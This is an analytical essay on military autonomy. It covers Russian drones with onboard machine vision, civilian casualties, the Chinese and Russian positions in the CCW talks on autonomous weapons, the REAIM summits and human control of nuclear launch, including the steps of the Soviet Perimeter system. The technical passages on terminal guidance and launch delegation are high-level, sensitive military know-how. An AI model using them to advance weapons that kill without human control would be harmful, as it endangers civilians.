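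The other option is terminal guidance. While the link works, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. Software on the drone stores the vehicle's appearance, finds it in each new video frame and steers toward it. Once the link fails, the pilot can no longer call off the attack if a child runs up to the vehicle, and the software may lock onto a similar vehicle nearby.

Kirichenko (2025) writes that AI has raised the accuracy of FPV drones from between 30% and 50% to about 80%. At 80% accuracy, a unit uses 1.25 drones per hit on average, compared with 2.5 at 40%. An army short of drones or trained pilots therefore has a strong reason to give up those last few seconds of control.

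Armies can also counter jamming without turning to autonomy. Russia has used large numbers of cable-guided drones, which give the pilot more control than radio did. Human approval will therefore disappear first where jamming is heavy and a cable is impractical, for instance on long flights, in large swarms or in launches from fast-moving vehicles. Russia's use of cables is weak evidence about its scruples, since a drone that the pilot can steer all the way is more likely to hit.

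### What the drones contain

According to CSIS, the Russian military rates its machine vision for target recognition and guidance of loitering munitions at levels 6 to 9 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. Level 6 is roughly a prototype that has worked in realistic conditions, and level 9 is a system proven in use. Russian engineers also have software called Platform-GNS Avtomat for training neural networks to recognize ground targets from the air. Yet CSIS describes Russian control of drones overall as human-centred "with limited autonomy". In early 2025, Russian military scholars thought Russia was 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones.

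Wreckage shows what Russia has actually put into its drones. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published the components of the V2U, a newer Russian attack drone, which included a small Nvidia Jetson Orin computer on a Chinese circuit board. Ukrainian specialists have also reported Nvidia Jetson modules in Lancets and in a Shahed-type drone, the long-range design that Russia adopted from Iran. These computers are powerful enough to analyse video in flight, so Russia is evidently paying for onboard machine vision.

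It is harder to establish what the software may do with that power. The Ukrainian service said that the V2U searches for and selects its own targets. If so, it is a fully autonomous weapon. But the same computer could also compare the ground below with stored pictures to navigate when satellite signals are jammed, or follow a target that a pilot has marked. Inspecting the circuit board cannot show which of these the software did on a given flight, and Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to Western chips in Russian weapons. Mako, for the Lieber Institute, concludes instead that machine vision helps Russian drones navigate and recognize targets while a human commander makes the final decision to attack, but also cites no examination of the software.

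| Drone | Best-supported evidence | Still a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet | An onboard computer suited to machine vision | That it picks targets without an operator |
| Shahed-type | Usually flies to coordinates that people set before launch; at least one reportedly carried a computer for machine vision | That some versions choose among targets on arrival |
| V2U | An onboard computer suited to machine vision | That it searches for and selects targets itself |

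A basic Shahed flies to coordinates that people chose, so it is not an autonomous weapon, though it can still kill anyone who has moved there since. Adding a camera and target recognition could make it more accurate, but could also leave the drone's software to select which object to hit, hundreds of kilometres from anyone who could stop it.

Russian drones are likely to become more autonomous. Since 2025 the Russian military has been collecting drone video and strike results in a central database, partly to train AI models that will reduce its reliance on human pilots. CSIS reports that the system links each pilot's footage to a personal identification number, which makes it hard to falsify results.

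### Civilian deaths and the abuse of control

Writing for the Lieber Institute, Mako uses the war in Ukraine to test Russia's assurance that human responsibility and technical safeguards will help autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war. In 2025 short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288, 120% more than in 2024. UN reports and Human Rights Watch describe widespread and systematic Russian attacks, including the deliberate hunting of civilians that people in Ukraine call a "human safari". Mako concludes that Russia's semi-autonomous and AI-enabled systems have so far been more likely to weaken compliance than strengthen it.

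The attacks with cable-guided drones refute part of Russia's case, since having a pilot with a clear view and the power to abort did not protect civilians. But those pilots abused their control rather than lost it. The casualty figures do not separate drones that a person steered to the end from drones that finished the attack alone, so it is unclear from them how many civilians, if any, died because software chose the wrong target. Mako judges that Ukraine has shown more restraint with similar technology, which suggests that orders and discipline matter more here than the guidance system.

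Russian commanders might have lost control of their pilots rather than their drones. That would explain a few crews acting against orders, but it does not explain a widespread and systematic pattern of attacks well. The new database also lets commanders find out which pilot struck which target, at least where units record their flights as instructed. If the attacks continue under that system, it will be harder to believe that commanders do not know about them.

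Evidence of actual loss of control would include a drone that switched from the truck its pilot had marked to an ambulance, a drone that attacked after its pilot tried to abort, or a run of strikes on Russia's own troops after jamming. An army that took the danger seriously would investigate such cases and restrict the software responsible. Russia has published no such investigation, but it has strong reasons to keep one secret.

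## What both governments accept and refuse in talks on autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In these talks, China and Russia both endorse human control of autonomous weapons. China also says it would accept a ban on some of these weapons, while Russia wants no new restrictions.

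### China's five traits

In 2016 China supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, modelled on the one that banned blinding lasers in advance. Its position paper of April 2018 did not repeat that support and defined the weapons very narrowly. A few days later its delegation called for a ban, but only on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, which would leave every country free to develop them. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, pointed out that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms that same day.

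Four years later China built a proposal on the 2018 definition. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states would ban, and acceptable ones, which they would regulate. An unacceptable weapon has these traits:

- It carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
- No person intervenes in its task or controls it at any point.
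- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggested a treaty against weapons "with all of the five characteristics". When Canada questioned the list at a July 2022 session of the CCW's expert group, China insisted that the five had to be taken together, according to *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2022).

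China's proposed ban would cover only weapons that cannot be stopped, so it would not apply to a swarm of armed drones that searches a stretch of coast and picks its own targets if an officer can recall it at any moment. If jamming cut the radio link, nobody could stop the swarm, but the ban still would not cover it unless it also attacked regardless of target and taught itself unexpected abilities. The laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot distinguish military targets from civilians, so China's ban would outlaw almost nothing that an army may lawfully use today.

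China's rules for acceptable weapons are more demanding. These weapons may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend them "at any time". Taken literally, this excludes the swarm once its link has failed, and the homing weapons that PLA Daily recommended for use under electronic interference. But China did not say how to treat weapons that are neither banned nor acceptable, and it would let each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons.

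Chinese delegates reject the charge that their definition is narrow. According to a study quoted in the online post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, they told interviewers that technology could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks such weapons are science fiction, but it doesn't address the main objection that a weapon can be dangerous with only three or four of the traits in the definition.

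The reply also suggests that Beijing is worried about other states' weapons. *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) concluded that China was concerned mainly with geopolitical risks, such as a more advanced state using autonomous weapons to start a war or pursue hegemony. A ban could help restrain that state. Kania added that the PLA treats international law partly as a way to restrict its opponents. In 2011, the PLA's own dictionary of military terms defined an AI weapon much more broadly, as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets, which would include the recallable swarm.

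Kania nevertheless thought the PLA was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Its commanders hesitate to give even human subordinates much freedom, so they would probably insist on weapons they could control. If so, China's diplomats are keeping open an option that its generals may not want to use in full.

### Russia's case for existing law

Russia sees no need for even a narrow ban on autonomous weapons. Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025) calls governments that want to rely on existing law "traditionalists", and Russia is among the firmest of them. Its diplomats argue that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons and that the commander who assigns a mission is responsible for the result. They also cite Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful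 before they adopt it. Russia says it carries out these reviews, but the article does not require it to publish them, so outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers looked for.

In 2022, Cuba's delegates said they were confused that Russia described an autonomous weapon as one that operates without human involvement, yet still held a human accountable for what it did. The Russian delegates replied that the individual who decides to use the weapon is responsible. That answer identifies someone to punish afterwards, but leaves open how that person can keep the weapon from attacking the wrong target, such as a bus.

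In a 2026 position paper on military AI, Russia suggested making systems more reliable and fault-tolerant, testing them in real operating conditions and letting only trained people operate them. It also suggested that states could limit an attack's targets, area, duration and scale, keep a way to intervene and switch the weapon off, and supervise the weapon's production and disposal. An engineer worried about losing control would want most of these safeguards. Testing in real operating conditions, in Syria, revealed Russia's problems with the Uran-9.

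But the safeguards are options, and Russia says that human control need not be direct. The swarm that nobody can recall might therefore count as controlled if its software kept it inside a ten-kilometre square and ended the attack after 20 minutes. Such limits reduce the harm a faulty swarm can do, but they don't protect people inside the square, such as a fishing crew.

| A swarm that picks its own targets | China's 2022 proposal | Russia's position |
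|---|---|---|
| An officer can recall it throughout the flight | Acceptable, if it also complies with the laws of war | Recall is one possible form of control |
| Jamming blocks the recall, but software limits the area and time | Neither banned nor acceptable | The limits may count as control |
| Nobody can recall it, it attacks regardless of target and it learns in unexpected ways | Banned | Existing law is enough |

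Russia is less consistent about reliability. In the same 2026 paper, it objected to international discussion of "reliability, explainability and traceability" as ways to prevent malfunctions, calling these categories subjective and non-legal. Yet it named reliability as both a benefit of military AI and a means of human control. Most likely, Russia wants reliable weapons but does not want foreigners to define reliability. Mako reports for the Lieber Institute that Russian diplomats have rejected "meaningful human control" as an international standard for much the same reason.

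Bode and colleagues also found that Russian delegates were inconsistent in treating autonomous weapons as a future technology. The delegates called talk of regulation premature on those grounds, but cited experience with existing systems when they praised the weapons' precision.

### From a lopsided vote to the word "elaborate"

On 6 November 2025 a UN General Assembly committee voted on a resolution calling for states to complete the elements of a possible agreement before the CCW's Review Conference a year later. It passed with 156 states in favour. Russia and the United States voted against and China abstained, according to Mako's article on China for the Lieber Institute.

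The abstention fits what China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had said a month earlier. It supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and wanted states to agree first on what the weapons are and what the rules should cover. A government can hold that position for a very long time without agreeing to start negotiations.

The CCW's expert group then met part of the condition. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, it adopted a report by consensus. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the report to diplomats the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting. He said it included a common characterization of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement of human control and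 judgment, and measures on accountability and on reducing risk throughout a weapon's life. China and Russia both joined the consensus rather than block a text that calls for human control.

Agreement had been easier to reach because the report was not binding and some of its content had been removed. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. It did not name the delegations, but Løvold blames the United States and Russia.

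At the same meeting, Russia welcomed the report, said its position "remains unchanged" and asked for a new mandate under which the group would remain a forum for discussion. China also welcomed the report and supported the continued development of rules under the CCW, but asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next stage. The group had just agreed on a characterization of the weapons, one of the things China had wanted first, but China still did not say that the conditions were mature.

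The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on new rules, and a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. According to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), it also kept out observers, including the European Union, and the other states continued the talks informally to get around its veto.

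Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to a group that campaigns for a treaty, tracked changes to the text on the final night of the talks. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

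*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press account published by ABC News, reports that states will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but have not committed to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that any rules proposed in those two years could be legally binding or optional.

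None of these accounts lists China among the states that weakened the text. Stanciuc reports that European diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules, a list that also omits China. This doesn't show that China worked for a treaty, because a government that preferred to wait had no need to object while Russia and the United States were doing so.

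### Whether refusing a treaty shows indifference

Russia's opposition to a treaty does not by itself show that its military is careless about autonomous weapons, because a government can refuse a treaty and still regulate its own forces. The United States also voted against the 2025 resolution and resisted binding rules in Geneva, but since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats call this standard flexible, and critics may find it too flexible. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, attributes the great powers' reluctance to their wish to preserve innovation, military advantage and their own status, none of which requires them to be careless about their weapons.

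Russia's refusal is therefore weak evidence about whether its generals care if a drone attacks their own trucks, because they can fix that problem themselves with better software and stricter orders.

A country's control over its own weapons is not enough to keep a crisis from moving too fast. A Russian abort button, for example, cannot stop another country's swarm from returning fire. A government that took this danger very seriously would want limits on its rivals, and could get them only by accepting some itself. Russia refuses even to negotiate, so it seems to value its freedom to develop weapons more than any protection an agreement might give it. The same criticism applies to the United States.

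The best defence of both governments is that a treaty might not restrain anyone. Inspectors can count missiles, but an army could remove a limit from a drone's software in an afternoon and restore it before they arrived. That risk would be a good reason to demand strict verification, but Russia has argued mainly that new rules are unnecessary. In its 2026 paper, Russia also warned against "arbitrary international oversight", a position that makes cheating harder to address.

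China's stated position is harder to fault. It has said since 2016 that existing law has gaps, and Bode and colleagues note that China doubts whether national weapon reviews are enough. But they also attended the talks and saw no urgency in the Chinese delegation. China's support for such a narrow ban is weak evidence of concern.

A campaign group counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted to prohibit any autonomous weapon that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Even a swarm with a working recall button could fail that test if its operators could not predict what it would attack. Support for a rule like this would therefore be much better evidence that a government takes loss of control seriously than support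 for a rule that only requires a way to recall the weapon.

### Military AI beyond the CCW

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produce non-binding declarations. China joined the United States and dozens of other countries in endorsing the declaration from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but declined to endorse the one from the second, in Seoul in 2024. Because of the war in Ukraine, the organizers did not invite Russia to either summit.

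At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the declaration, and both China and the United States declined. The declaration emphasized human control, clear military command and risk assessment, according to BTW Media. China declined even though its delegate, Li Chijiang, told the summit that weapons must "always remain under human control".

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates an explanation by Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter. Jin objected that "responsible use" was vague and that rules might lock in Western technological dominance. Jin also wrote that China was catching up quickly and needed to preserve "strategic space" to develop and deploy military AI. This is a journalist's analysis, not a government statement, but it is unusually frank for a Chinese newspaper.

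Russia calls the REAIM summits "destructive" and argues that a small group of countries uses them to write standards and then impose them on everyone else. It also objects to basing new talks on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI, because some states did not support the resolution. Russia therefore objects to more than binding law. It wants to discuss military AI in the CCW, where it has a veto that it lacks in the General Assembly.

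China's leaders use stronger language about AI in general. In July 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The collection also includes a Chinese demand that "autonomous machine killing does not occur" and that people keep the ability to press a stop button. Neither statement commits the PLA to a specific rule, but they show that Beijing is comfortable with the idea of a stop button, which is also the part of its 2022 proposal that would restrict weapons most if China enforced it.

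### Nuclear launch

China's clearest commitment concerns nuclear weapons. When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use them. The statement is one sentence long and includes no way to verify compliance. It also does not exclude AI from the systems that detect an attack and advise the leadership, where a false alarm could mislead the person who decides.

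China gives up little by keeping this promise. Xi would hardly want software to start a nuclear war without his approval, and neither would a party that insists on absolute control of the army. The statement may still be useful, because it is public and each side can now hold the other to it. China did not build on it in A Coruña, where the published summary of Li's remarks set out principles for military AI at some length without mentioning nuclear weapons.

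Britain, France and the United States had made a broader declaration in 2022, promising human control of, and involvement in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. Russia joined neither that declaration nor the one in Lima. Its nine-page 2026 paper on military AI does not mention nuclear weapons.

Russia also inherited a system that makes the subject awkward. Soviet engineers built Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", in the 1980s. They feared that an American strike could kill the leadership before anyone ordered retaliation. Former Soviet officers, notably Valery Yarynich, who worked on it, have described how it operates:

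1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, radiation and shocks in the ground.
3. The system checks whether its communication links with the General Staff still work.
4. If it detects explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. If the crew decides to act, it launches command rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

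In these accounts, Perimeter is semi-automatic because people switch it on and a separate crew makes the final decision. The designers considered a version without the crew and rejected it. Yarynich thought Perimeter made accidental war less likely, because a leader who trusts it does not have to launch within minutes of a warning that may be false. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty, but how much of the old design survives is secret.

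If Perimeter still has a crew, it would satisfy a promise that a human decides whether to launch, because any human would meet that condition. The officers in the bunker would have a few instruments and no contact with their government. They would also know that the system had been built for the situation it was reporting, which would make the report hard to doubt.
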